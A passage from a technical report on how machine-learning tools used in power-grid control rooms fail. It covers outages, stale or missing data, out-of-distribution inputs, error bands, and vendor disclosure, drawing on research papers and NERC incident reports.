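| Intact grid and single outages | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.077 |
| Intact grid, single and double outages | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

The model trained only on the intact grid had an error 26 times as large when one line or generator was missing. Adding single outages to the training data removed most of that error and also helped with double outages, which the model had never seen. The total stayed at 54,000 training cases, so the improvement came from the variety of cases rather than their number. The added outages made the model somewhat less accurate on the intact grid.

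When two components were out, the average mismatch for the model trained on single outages was twice that on the intact grid, but the mismatch at the worst bus was about 30 times as large (36 units against 1.2, though the larger figure varied widely between training runs). The worst-bus comparison matters more to an operator, who is looking for the one line that will overload. Newton-Raphson had an average mismatch of about 0.000003. Rivera and colleagues left three or more simultaneous outages to future work.

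*PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 13 grids. With two lines out, the average voltage error on a 14-bus grid roughly doubled, but only from 0.03% to 0.07% of the nominal voltage, and the model stayed accurate even on a grid with 6,470 buses. However, small voltage errors can still produce a large error in a line's flow, because the flow depends on small differences between the voltages at the line's two ends.

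Adding random outages to the training data, an obvious remedy, had mixed results in an extreme test. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) trained three graph models on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses, then applied them to a 500-bus grid that was not in the training data. Two extra random outages in each training case improved one model but sometimes made the other two worse, possibly because some of the resulting grids were physically impossible. Random changes to the lines' electrical properties worked better, reducing one model's error by up to 54.6%. Two of the models also did better when trained to minimise the power mismatch instead of copying a solver's answers. These models still performed worse than models trained on the 500-bus grid.

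Developers can also choose which outages to train on by their impact. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) studies a related problem, finding the cheapest generation that respects the grid's limits. It reports that training on a small set of high-impact outages is enough for good results on single outages in general, and that even without this training the predictions are accurate for most of them. Operators using a model without this training would need to know which outages it predicts inaccurately.

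Checking a learned power flow prediction takes much less computation than calculating the answer. A computer puts the predicted voltages into the balance equations, which immediately shows any mismatch. The control room can then send the bad cases to a conventional solver. *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) instead adds a physics-based correction step after the neural network's prediction to reduce the mismatch. Its tests include 100 random line outages on the 118-bus grid.

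The conventional solver, which serves as the backup, can also fail. In the tests by Rivera and colleagues, Newton-Raphson found a solution for only 65.7% of the 118-bus cases and 43.4% of the 500-bus cases. A control room would probably get better results, because the test set included grids on the edge of voltage collapse and the solver started every case from the same standard guess. Control rooms can usually start from the last known solution. But after drastic switching, when operators most need the backup, that solution is a poorer starting point and the solver may be at its least reliable.

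### Learned security assessment

A grid can lose stability within seconds of a short circuit, even if every flow is within its limit. Engineers check for this by simulating the generators' behaviour in small time steps, one fault at a time. A learned security assessment replaces the simulation with a classifier that uses the present loads, generation and voltages to label the grid stable or unstable for a given fault.

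These classifiers often assume a particular topology without stating it. The correct label depends on both the measured state of the grid and the scenario, meaning the topology and the fault. Developers commonly train one classifier per fault with the scenario fixed, so the classifier learns the correct labels for that scenario only. If the scenario changes, loads and voltages that were stable before may be unstable. Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026), in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, conclude that a change of topology invalidates the classifiers, with no theoretical limit on how wrong they can be.

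Retraining hundreds of classifiers after every switching action is impractical. Arowolo and colleagues instead used a general model, pretrained on 100 million artificial datasets, that takes labelled examples as part of its input and needs no retraining. They tested it on a 68-bus grid with 22 faults, each ending when a line trips. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on stable cases and its accuracy on unstable cases.

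The model's balanced accuracy was 93.5% for faults with 1,200 examples each. For a fault missing from the original examples, with ten newly simulated cases added, it was 87.3%, and for a fault at an entirely new location it was 80.0%. The share of unstable cases that the model labelled stable rose from 10% for the familiar faults to 16% for new faults and 22% for new locations. Simulating ten cases takes about two seconds of computing on a grid this small, so adding them is quick, provided someone notices that the scenario is new. The test changed the topology only after each fault, when the line tripped, so it doesn't show how the model would perform with a line already out for maintenance.

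Deng and colleagues varied the topology when training their model, which assesses voltage stability from the half-second of measurements after a fault. It is therefore better suited to triggering emergency action than to helping an operator plan. The model infers the connections between buses from how similarly they respond, not from a separate record of the topology, so a wrong breaker status would not affect its assessment. The researchers tested it on a 69-bus part of a provincial grid in South China. One or two of five chosen lines were out during training, and the final test used outages of one or two of five different lines.

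The new model's accuracy fell only from 99.2% with familiar outages to 97.7% with unfamiliar ones, while the accuracy of a decision tree, a much simpler model, fell from 89.5% to 86.4%. But of the 769 unstable cases in each test, the new model missed 3 with familiar outages and 22 with unfamiliar ones, so the errors that could lead to a blackout became about seven times as common. Disconnecting one or two of five lines gives at most 15 configurations, all close to the normal grid, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would perform on a grid split into separate parts after a blackout.

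Arowolo and colleagues advise operators to validate the model's output before making a decision. Stability labels are harder to validate than power flow results, because the only full check on a "stable" label is the slow simulation that the tool was meant to replace. Simulating only the cases labelled unstable would save time and catch false alarms, but it would not catch unstable cases wrongly labelled stable, which are the dangerous errors. After unusual switching, operators may do better to simulate the faults closest to the changed lines, whatever their labels.

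### Recommenders of switching actions

A tool that recommends switching takes the grid's topology as input and recommends changes to it. Each switching action creates a new configuration, so an operator who follows several recommendations in a row may move the grid outside the range of configurations in the tool's training data.

de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, tested such recommenders on a simulated 14-bus grid, with no human operators involved. They trained neural networks to imitate expert programs that choose actions by simulating their effects on line loading. The training data covered the full grid and six single-line outages. The researchers then tested the networks with either of two other lines out.

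The plain network received the switch positions as a list of numbers. The best graph model received the existing connections and those that switching could create. In a second test, each network ran the simulated grid for a day at a time, with random outages of the two unfamiliar lines. A day counted as completed if the grid could deliver enough power throughout.

| | Plain network | Graph model | Graph model trained on these two outages |
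| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched the expert, familiar topologies | 76.6% | 78.5% | – |
| Matched the expert, unfamiliar outages | 34.7% | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| Days completed, advice unchecked | 83.7% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Days completed, advice checked by simulation | 87.9% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| Days completed, with a full search during overloads as well | 94.5% | 95.4% | 98.5% |

The plain network matched the expert less than half as often on the unfamiliar outages. The graph model's match rate fell by 13 percentage points, so a map of the connections helped a great deal but did not make the model as good as one trained on those outages. Both models completed more days than might be expected from their match rates, probably because different actions can relieve the same overload. A policy of doing nothing completed 54.2% of days.

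The program simulated each recommended action and did nothing if the action would have pushed a line over its limit. This helped every network, but the check can only reject bad advice, not give the operator good advice. A full search during overloads supplied some good advice but took longer. The most thorough search took 4.7 seconds per decision, compared with 0.016 seconds for the graph model with its check. That is fast enough for 14 buses, but the number of options grows enormously with the size of the grid.

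The graph model was also less accurate when switching was unusual, even under familiar outages. It matched the expert 95.3% of the time when every substation was in its default arrangement, with everything on one busbar, but only 64.1% of the time when at least one substation was split across two busbars. It also recommended rare actions less often than the expert chose them. An operator facing an unusual configuration therefore shouldn't take a lack of suggestions as evidence that no switching action would help.

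Results from a 14-bus grid may exaggerate the problem for larger ones. *Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting* (2025) found that the loss of accuracy on unseen outages shrinks as grids get larger, because one missing line has less effect on the grid as a whole. Flows near the missing line can still change a lot, however, and an average over a large grid would hide errors there. For an operator, an outage's distance from the line being checked is probably a better warning sign than the number of outages on the whole grid.

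### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions, TenneT's switching optimiser, avoids the mistake in the triangle example because it calculates flows from a model of the network. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes it as combining dynamic programming, which builds a long plan out of the best shorter ones, with rules of thumb from grid engineering. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) lists DC load flow among its keywords. This simplified calculation divides the power according to impedance, as in the triangle. With the direct line marked as open, it gives 90 MW through bus 2 whether or not the line has ever been open.

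The calculation can still be wrong. If lost data leave the open line marked as closed, it gives 30 MW, and a check that uses the same network model will not catch the error. DC load flow also ignores differences in voltage level, so a plan can pass the calculation and still leave the voltage too low in part of the grid. A plan for tomorrow can also be wrong if the forecasts it relies on are wrong.

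GridOptions lets operators compare several plans for the next 24 hours by how well each keeps the grid within its security limits and how complicated it is to carry out. Operators decide which plan to use, if any, and do the switching themselves. De Jong and colleagues report that the tool covers only eight substations and is too slow for use closer to real time, but that even simple plans could reduce line congestion by 10–20%.

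*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a TenneT researcher, gives the fullest published account of the tool's limits. The paper reports that the tool still needs measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability. The tool runs separately from the other control-room software, and operators can't yet enter their own plan to compare with the tool's. The paper also suggests an alert for when the tool recommends an action it has never recommended before. Without reliability figures, nobody can define the tool's operating envelope or tell operators whether its plans work as well with two lines out for maintenance as on the intact grid.

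Operators also cannot judge a plan by whether it worked last week. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) tested a different optimiser on data from two European grid operators and reports that the same optimisation produced vastly different results at different times on the same grid.

Operators sometimes have good reasons to refuse a plan that passes every calculation. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) asked operators whether they would switch to proposed topologies and, if not, why. The researchers, who include staff of TenneT and the grid company Elia Group, turned the answers into constraints for optimisers. When an operator refuses such a plan, the reason may be something the program leaves out, and counting the refusal as under-reliance would be a mistake.

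GridOptions currently has no learned components, but de Jong and colleagues report that its developers propose using machine learning to speed up the calculations. This would let the tool cover more substations and work closer to real time. A German project, described in *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control*, is comparing graph networks with conventional load-flow programs and aims to build a control-room recommender. If a neural network replaced the load-flow step in GridOptions, the tool could start making the triangle mistake, and operators would need to know which topologies the network was trained on.

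## What happens when data are missing, stale or unlike anything seen before?

A model trained for the weather and grid topology it faces can still give a bad forecast because a measurement never reached it. Suppose a meter at a wind farm's substation measures 300 MW. A device in the substation sends the value to the control room every few seconds. There, the data-collection system (SCADA) adds a time stamp and a quality flag and passes the value to the operators' screens, the state estimator and an archive. Forecasting tools often take their inputs from the archive.

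When a communication link fails, the archive may hold the last value it received, an estimate, or a zero, depending on the system's settings. A quality flag may record the failure, but that helps the forecast only if the developers made the flag one of the model's inputs. Most neural networks can't run with an empty input, so some program has to fill the gap with a number first.

In an invented example, a model predicts the wind farm's output one hour ahead as

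0.9 × latest measured output + 0.1 × output implied by the weather forecast

By 3 p.m. the wind has dropped and the farm is producing 120 MW. The weather forecast implies 100 MW for 4 p.m., but the farm actually produces 110 MW.

| What the model receives at 3 p.m. | Input | Forecast for 4 p.m. | Forecast minus actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The correct measurement | 120 MW | 118 MW | +8 MW |
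| The last value before the failure | 300 MW | 280 MW | +170 MW |
| The farm's average for that hour | 200 MW | 190 MW | +80 MW |
| Zero | 0 MW | 10 MW | −100 MW |

All four forecasts would look the same on the screen. The model performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so it produces a number whatever the input.

Physics can supply a better estimate of a missing reading than an average can. The power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, so if two lines bring in 200 and 150 MW and a third carries 120 MW away, a fourth line whose meter has failed must carry away 230 MW. The state estimator uses the same kind of redundancy across the whole grid, but can't once too many meters in one place have failed. Stewart and colleagues mention a proposal to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to improve state estimation where measurements are unavailable.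 A forecasting model could then take the AI's guesses as input, and an operator looking at the forecast would have no sign that it was partly based on guesses.

### Missing, stale and wrong data

Operators can tell some data failures from others by what the screen shows:

| | On the screen | What can reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing data | A blank, a zero or a value with a "bad quality" flag | The flag, or a sudden drop to zero |
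| Stale data | A normal value that has stopped changing | The time stamp, or a neighbouring meter that is still moving |
| Wrong data | A normal value that keeps changing | A conflict with other measurements |

NERC publishes short accounts of incidents, which it calls lessons learned, to help other companies avoid similar ones. The incidents below involved conventional software, but a machine-learning tool in the same control room would have received the same data.

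Missing data are the easiest to notice. NERC's *Loss of Substation Data Circuits to SCADA* (2018) describes a company that was moving its data collection from one control centre to another. Its telecommunications provider disconnected the circuits from the first centre, but the provider's own network failed before it could connect them to the second. The company lost monitoring and control of most of its substations for more than 30 minutes. Staff noticed the problem within minutes, and the company sent people to its key substations. The provider needed about eight hours to restore all the circuits. In a longer case from NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide*, a fibre-optic path failed while its microwave backup was out for planned work, which cut off several remote substations for 11 hours and 30 minutes.

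Stale data can be obvious too, if everything freezes together. *NERC Lessons Learned* (Hatch, 2023), a presentation to PJM's members, describes a company whose network switch only partly failed, so the backup didn't take over properly. The operators noticed frozen screens, and the company had no working monitoring for more than 30 minutes, until it switched to its backup control centre.

In a more troubling case, reported by Hatch (2022) in *NERC Lessons Learned*, a company loaded a new network model, and a software fault then let its state estimator keep producing results on schedule from power measurements that had stopped updating. The company later added alerts for any analogue measurement, such as a power flow, that had not updated for 15 minutes, and any digital one, such as a breaker's status, that had not updated for an hour.

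Those limits may be too long for a machine-learning tool. A model that issues a forecast every five minutes could issue three from stale inputs before the 15-minute alert. Checking whether a value has changed, instead of whether a new reading has arrived, would sometimes catch the problem sooner. But it would also raise false alarms, because solar output stays at zero all night and a wind farm can stay at its maximum for hours in a strong wind.

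Data can be stale even when the connection is working. In one of three incidents in PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a link had degraded until it carried traffic in only one direction. The servers appeared healthy but were not transmitting data. In another, an encrypted connection between two control centres stayed active while a fault blocked the data. Time stamps can help detect stale data, but they depend on accurate clocks. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, reports a case in which replacing a failed satellite clock with one that had the wrong time settings led to a loss of monitoring and control.

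Wrong data are the hardest to catch because each value arrives on time and looks reasonable. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a company that received data from its neighbours through two sets of servers. The database on the backup set had become corrupted, and its index had shifted, so values arrived under the wrong names. Whenever the software changed from one set to the other, hundreds of devices appeared to open or close. Two parts of the modelled grid became isolated from the rest, and the state estimator stopped finding a solution. A neural network with the same shifted inputs would have used one line's flow as another's and still produced a result.

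A well-meant repair can have the same effect. Hatch also describes engineers who wired in the signal from a sensor on a nearby line because their own voltage sensor was failing, as companies had done for years. This time the borrowed signal falsely indicated good voltage across an open breaker, and the automatic equipment closed breakers into a permanent fault several times in quick succession.

It is hard to say how often these problems happen, because the lessons cover only a selection of incidents. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two more lessons in June 2026, one on a SCADA failover and one on a loss of telecommunications.

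### What operators already have for conventional tools

The state estimator has a built-in test that a forecasting model lacks. It looks for the grid condition x that best fits all the measurements at once, by minimising

Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is what that meter would show if the grid were in condition x, and σᵢ is the meter's usual error. Like Newton-Raphson, the program corrects a guess until the changes become negligible, which engineers call convergence. If the data contradict each other badly, the program may never converge, and the control room gets an alarm instead of an estimate. If it converges but one measurement fits poorly, it can mark that measurement as suspect.

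The test is better at detecting a partial failure than a complete one. A single frozen meter among hundreds of live ones soon gives readings that conflict with those of its neighbours. But if every meter freezes at the same moment, the readings still agree with each other, because they accurately describe the grid at that moment.

When operators can see that the estimator has failed, they have something to fall back on. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes an estimator that found no solution for 37 minutes, which also stopped the what-if calculations. The operators could still see the telemetry and control the grid, and the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees several companies' grids, had its own estimator, which kept working. The company with the corrupted database likewise asked its reliability coordinator to watch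 the what-if cases, and used a simpler backup calculation in the meantime.

Two NERC standards require companies to tell operators about problems like these. IRO-018 applies to reliability coordinators, and TOP-010 to transmission operators and balancing authorities. The text of IRO-018-1(i), *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, has three requirements. The coordinator must have criteria for the quality of its real-time data, show that quality to the operator, and address problems with the data's supplier when poor data affect its assessments. It must do much the same for the quality of its analysis. It must also have a monitor that notifies operators if the program that processes alarms fails, because they could otherwise mistake the failure for a period without alarms. FERC, which approved both standards in 2016, had NERC raise the risk rating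 of the data requirement from medium to high, but the analysis requirement is still rated medium.

The standard sets no limit on how old a measurement may be or how poor a fit may be, so companies have to set their own. In slides on real-time assessments, NERC (2023) asks companies how they identify stale data, how they tell a data issue from a model issue, and when they can no longer rely on the state estimator. A learned security assessment would probably fall under the analysis requirement if a control room used it for real-time assessments. A day-ahead load forecast probably would not, because the requirements cover only real-time monitoring and assessment.

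A blackout in Wyoming and neighbouring states shows how much can go wrong even with these protections. On 13 November 2025 the utility PacifiCorp opened a 500-kilovolt line for planned work. Voltage collapsed, and within six seconds more than 250,000 customers had lost power. *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), a joint investigation by NERC and WECC, the organisation that oversees reliability in the western grid, found problems with the conventional tools in several control rooms.

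PacifiCorp's what-if calculation had shown no violations, even though it predicted that the voltage at an important 500-kilovolt bus would fall to 450 kilovolts. That should have raised an alarm, but nobody had enabled the alarm when the bus went into service in 2020. The program also had no realistic limit on how much 43% of its generators could support the voltage, so the calculation converged on a solution that the real power plants could not deliver. Convergence shows only that the program's equations have a solution, even if they are the wrong equations.

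The reliability coordinator, RC West, had a better warning, because its own calculation showed low voltages if the line went out. But in the previous two months the same calculation had failed to solve about 64 times for cases in that area, and separate studies had then found no real problem. WECC and NERC conclude that RC West had less confidence in the results because of this history and because a display made it hard to see whether an automatic protection scheme was active. RC West asked an engineer to check the results and did not tell PacifiCorp to wait. This is a case of under-reliance by working operators that had serious consequences, but it is a single incident that investigators reconstructed afterwards.

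Stale data then made the damage hard to see. At 12:20, 23 minutes before the collapse, values that RC West received from the neighbouring area stopped changing for 64 minutes. The lost link and the large number of disconnected lines and plants kept RC West's state estimator from converging for 32 minutes. With that limited view, RC West decided it had no immediate need to start its restoration plan. At another company, Black Hills Energy, the display showed dead lines as in service because it relied on the position of their breakers, which were still closed.

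### What a learned tool would need to show

A forecasting tool could give operators the same kind of information that IRO-018 requires for real-time assessments. Next to the forecast, the screen would show the age of the oldest important input, which inputs are estimated rather than measured, and whether the tool has switched to a backup.

A simple count of lost inputs would be misleading because some inputs matter much more than others. In the wind farm example, the measurement is one of two inputs but carries 90% of the weight. One input in a model with 200 might matter just as much, yet its loss would appear as only 0.5%. Developers can measure how much each input matters by taking a set of past cases, removing one input at a time, filling the gap as the control room's software would, and recording how much the error grows. The results belong in the model card because a tool that meets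 its standard with all inputs present may miss it when one is frozen. Trainers could also use the results to choose which data losses to include in a lesson.

A developer can also prepare the model for gaps by deleting some inputs during training and adding a marker that shows which ones are missing. The wind farm model could then learn to use only the weather forecast when the measurement is marked as missing. It would have predicted 100 MW for 4 p.m., only 10 MW too low.

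Deleting inputs at random during training seldom removes a whole region's data, just as choosing line outages at random seldom includes several lines in one valley. A telecommunications failure can cut off data from every wind farm in a region at once. If the training data never have more than a few inputs missing, scattered over the whole grid, a regional loss is still an out-of-distribution input. The missing-data marker also does not help with stale or wrong data unless another program has recognised them.

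Stewart and colleagues suggest that where errors have serious consequences, AI may need hybrid designs with fallback and manual conditions. For a forecast, the fallback could be a simpler model with fewer inputs. Operators would have to know how accurate that model is, because the forecast on their screen might look the same after the switch.

### Three ways to detect an unfamiliar input

Sometimes all the data are correct, but the day's conditions are unlike any the tool was trained on. A program can check for this in several ways, but each misses some cases.

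One way is to measure how far the current inputs are from past ones. The simplest version checks whether each input lies within the range in the training data, which would catch a record low temperature. It would not catch an unusual combination of ordinary values. Take two neighbouring wind farms whose outputs have a correlation of ρ = 0.95, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. Let a and b be their outputs, measured in standard deviations from their averages. A distance that takes the correlation into account, named after the statistician Mahalanobis, is

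D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both farms are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.0, which is ordinary for a windy day. If one is two above and the other two below, D is about 12.6, which is very unusual. A range check would treat both days alike. The large distance might be caused by a front between the two farms or a frozen meter at one of them.

Distance reflects only the model's inputs. If schools close in a storm and the model has no input for closures, the day looks familiar. It also looks familiar during a grid outage if the topology isn't an input, or after a lasting change in people's habits, as in the pandemic, when demand was abnormal even though the weather was normal. A frozen value is one the system has seen before, so if every input freezes on an ordinary afternoon, the distance stays small for as long as the failure lasts.

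A second way is to run several models and check how far apart their forecasts are. In the earlier example of extreme cold, the straight-line model and the decision trees differed by about 10 GW at 0°F. They would have agreed closely at 30°F, where both had plenty of data, so a gap that large is a good sign that at least one of the forecasts is unreliable. Control rooms such as PJM's, which already combine several models, could show this spread with little extra work.

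But models can agree and be wrong together. Write each model's error as a part c that all of them share and a part eᵢ of its own:

fᵢ − y = c + eᵢ

The difference between any two forecasts is then eᵢ − eⱼ, because the shared error c cancels. Models that learned from the same three winters, or that use the same weather forecast or the same frozen meter, can therefore have a large c and very little spread. Variety among the models helps only to the extent that it replaces shared errors with separate ones. Three models with different data and methods do this better than three neural networks trained on the same data with different starting values.

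The third way is to track recent errors and raise an alarm when their average passes a limit. This works without knowing why the forecast is wrong, so it can catch changes that leave the inputs looking normal, including closures and new habits. But the alarm comes late, because the error in a forecast of tomorrow's evening peak isn't known until tomorrow evening, when there is no time to warm up another large plant. Recent errors can also mislead operators, as they did PJM's staff during Winter Storm Elliott, when low load in the morning led them to lower the next day's forecast.

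Stale data can prevent an error monitor from detecting a bad forecast. At 4 p.m. in the wind farm example, the forecast from the frozen input was 280 MW and the frozen meter still showed 300 MW. The monitor would record an error of only 20 MW, although the true error was 170 MW. A model that relies heavily on the latest measurement can appear to improve while the meter is frozen, because the reading used to check its forecasts has stopped changing.

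Someone also has to set the limit for each alarm. A check that runs every five minutes runs 288 times a day, so a limit that 1% of ordinary cases exceed would cause about three false alarms a day. RC West's calculation had failed to solve for the Wyoming area about once a day on average, which was enough to weaken confidence in it. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but miss more of the unusual days. Developers could test this trade-off on past data, but with ten storms on record they could not measure the share of missed storms precisely.

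### Why an error band can mislead when it matters most

Many forecasts come with a band, such as 127 GW plus or minus 2.5 GW, that is supposed to contain the actual value nine times out of ten. Depending on how the developer built it, the band may not widen when the forecast is less reliable, even though an operator might expect it to.

The simplest method takes the band from past errors. Suppose these follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero, and 90% of them lie within ±2.5 GW. In a normal distribution 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation is 2.5 / 1.645 = 1.52 GW. Now a storm makes the errors k times as spread out while the band stays the same. The share of actual values that the band covers becomes

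2Φ(1.645 / k) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With k = 1 this gives 90%. If the spread doubles, it gives 59%, and if the spread triples, 42%. The screen still says 90%. A true 90% band would now have to be ±7.5 GW.

That calculation assumes that the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low during the storm. If the forecast is also 5 GW too low on average, the same band covers only about 24% of actual values. PJM's day-ahead errors in Elliott and Fern, both around 10 GW, would have been far outside a ±2.5 GW band, though that width is hypothetical.

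A yearly average would hide the low coverage on storm days, as with the two invented forecasts compared earlier. If the band has 90% coverage on 355 ordinary days and 42% on 10 storm days, its coverage over the whole year is 88.7%.

Other models use the inputs to produce both the forecast and the width of the band. They can learn that errors are larger in cold weather if the training data include enough cold days. At temperatures below any in the data, both the forecast and the width are extrapolations. The band may widen, but nobody has tested whether it widens enough.

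Conformal prediction is a popular way to build bands without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. The developer sets aside past cases that the model did not train on, runs the model on them and sorts the errors by size. With 99 such cases, the 90th smallest error becomes the half-width of a 90% band. If the new case is like the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90.

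The guarantee depends on new cases being "like the old ones". Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order, with the new one included, would not change their probabilities. A record storm does not meet this condition. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all kinds of days, so a band that covers 92% of mild days and 50% of stormy ones can still meet it.

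A developer could build a separate band for storms from storm data alone. A 90% band needs at least nine past storms, and a 95% band needs at least 19. With nine or ten storms, the half-width of the 90% band is the largest error on record. This reflects how little anyone knows, but one freak storm would then set the width for years.

Adaptive versions change the band as results come in. In a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the target miss rate α (10% for a 90% band) stays fixed, while the rate αₜ that the program uses to build each new band moves up or down:

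αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last actual value fell outside the band and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next band, and each hit raises it by half a percentage point. It therefore takes nine hits to offset one miss, which keeps long-run coverage near 90% even when conditions change.

Good long-run performance is little help in a two-day storm, because the band widens only after a miss and a daily peak forecast produces only one result a day. By the time the band has widened enough, the storm may be over, and operators then get needlessly wide bands in mild weather. After three misses in a row in this example, αₜ falls below zero and the band becomes infinitely wide, which is safe but gives a dispatcher no information. A smaller γ avoids such jumps but makes the band react more slowly.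 In 2022, Margaux Zaffran and colleagues tested the approach on French day-ahead electricity prices, running it with several values of γ at once and giving more weight to those that had recently done better. That removes the need to pick one value in advance, but it still relies on past misses. Adaptive bands are better suited to forecasts for the next few minutes, because the results arrive quickly as long as the meters are working.

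NERC has advised that machine-learning tools should warn operators when inputs fall outside the acceptable range. It has also said that confidence intervals share the models' weakness on unfamiliar inputs. The warning therefore has to come from a separate check on the inputs, because the interval may stay narrow on the days when operators need to doubt it. The warning and the interval also have to be consistent on the screen. If a warning about record cold appears beside "127 GW ± 2.5 GW, 90% confidence", a busy dispatcher has to decide which to believe. The tool could remove the interval while the warning is on, or label it as the error range for days like those in the training data.

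## What do vendors disclose about where their tools fail?

A vendor can learn things about a tool that no single customer can. It knows which data went into the training, it can rerun its tests on storms or holidays alone, and it hears complaints from every control room that bought the product. Trainers who want to teach a tool's operating envelope should therefore start by asking the vendor. This checklist covers most of what they need (the answers are invented):

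| Ask for | Example of a usable answer | What a trainer can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training period and region | Hourly load in one utility's area, July 2022 to June 2025 | Look up the coldest, hottest and windiest days in the data |
| Required inputs | Temperature at 12 stations every hour; 40 load meters, no reading older than 10 minutes | Choose which lost signals operators should practise with |
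| Error broken down by condition | 2% on 350 ordinary days; 9% and usually too low on 15 days with freezing rain in the forecast | Tell operators when to rely on the tool less, and by how much |
| Behaviour when inputs are missing | Repeats the last value for 30 minutes, then switches to a simpler model and shows an amber label | Show operators what the switch looks like |
| Known failure conditions | Solar forecast too high after snow, until the panels clear | Build a practice case around it |
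| Version history | Version 5.2, 3 March: new weather provider, storm tests not repeated | Check whether last year's lesson still holds |

The dates that a vendor's data covers are more useful than the length of time alone. With the dates, anyone can check weather records to see whether "three years of data" includes a severe winter.

An error figure should include the direction of the errors and the number of cases measured. A forecast that is 10% too high in one storm and 10% too low in the next is off by an average of 10%, and so is a forecast that is 10% too low both times. Operators can only hold more reserve for the first forecast, but they can correct the second if its error stays in the same direction beyond two storms.

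The condition a vendor uses to report failures must also be one that operators can recognise in advance. If a vendor sorts its test days by how much snow fell, the results describe days that nobody could have identified with certainty the afternoon before. Sorting them by forecast snowfall gives results that match what operators know when they decide, because it includes days when snow was forecast but didn't fall.

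A breakdown by condition shows only the failures that someone thought to look for. Customers' fault reports can reveal others, so the checklist should have separate lines for known failure conditions and version history. Without a version history, an operator at ERCOT in December 2022 would have had no reason to suspect that month's software upgrade. Some models also retrain every week, which can change the conditions they handle reliably without a new version number.

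Much of this would fit in a model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. They recommended reporting results separately for the factors likely to affect them, including the environment and the instruments that supply the data. For a grid tool, those would be the weather and the meters.

### What one commercial forecaster publishes

The comparison between Enverus and PJM for 26–30 January 2026, with average errors of 1.83% and 3.89%, comes from Enverus' *Precision Power Forecasting*. The measure is the mean absolute percentage error:

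(100/n) × Σ |forecast − actual| / actual

Five days have 120 hours, so n is 120 if Enverus counted every hour. It also gives figures for the on-peak period, 1.77% for its own forecast and 4.08% for PJM's. On-peak hours in PJM's market normally run from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. on weekdays, which makes 80 of the 120 hours. The error in the other 40 hours then follows:

- Enverus: (120 × 1.83 − 80 × 1.77) / 40 = 1.95%
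- PJM: (120 × 3.89 − 80 × 4.08) / 40 = 3.51%

Enverus was slightly less accurate at night than by day, while PJM was more accurate at night. This is the only breakdown by condition that the published figures allow, and a trainer has to calculate it.

The average could also be this low despite a serious miss. Errors of 12% in three morning hours and 1.57% in the other 117 would still average 1.83%. At a load of 136 GW, a 12% error is about 16 GW. Enverus has charted the hourly errors, but its written account doesn't give the largest one.

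The comparison is hard to generalise from because PJM's forecasts that week were consistently too high. Enverus describes its own model as "more conservative", meaning that it predicted less load, and any forecast that tended to run low would have looked good that week. For example, cutting PJM's forecast by 3% would have reduced the error for 27 January 2026 from 10.8 GW too high to 6.4 GW too high. But the same cut would have made the forecast for 23 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, 12.8 GW too low instead of 9.0 GW. Nothing suggests that Enverus works this way, but a single week of overforecasting isn't enough to tell whether its model is more accurate or just predicts lower load.

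"Conservative" also means something different to a grid operator, for whom a load forecast that is too low is riskier than one that is too high. Enverus is addressing energy traders, who can lose money on an error in either direction, and points to the money they could have saved by using its forecast.

A vendor can also choose which weeks to write about. The United States has seven regional grid operators, so there are 364 weekly comparisons a year. A vendor no more accurate than the operators would still come out ahead in about half of them and could publish any of those. Enverus cites a 25-year record of forecasting load more accurately than grid operators. Yearly figures for that record would answer this objection, but Enverus gives none in this account.

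A fair comparison also requires forecasts issued at the same time, because one issued late in the evening can take into account newer weather data and some school closures. Enverus doesn't give its issue time. A trainer would also need to check the dates before matching them with weather records, since in places Enverus dates the Monday of that week 25 January and the Tuesday 26 January, each a day too early.

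Of the items on the checklist, the Enverus article gives the region and an average error for one cold week. It doesn't give the training period, the inputs, what happens when an input is missing, the model version, or any condition in which the product does worse. But a marketing article wouldn't be expected to be as complete as a manual. Vendors usually keep manuals, test reports and contracts private, so they may tell customers more than they publish.

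### Control-room software and open models

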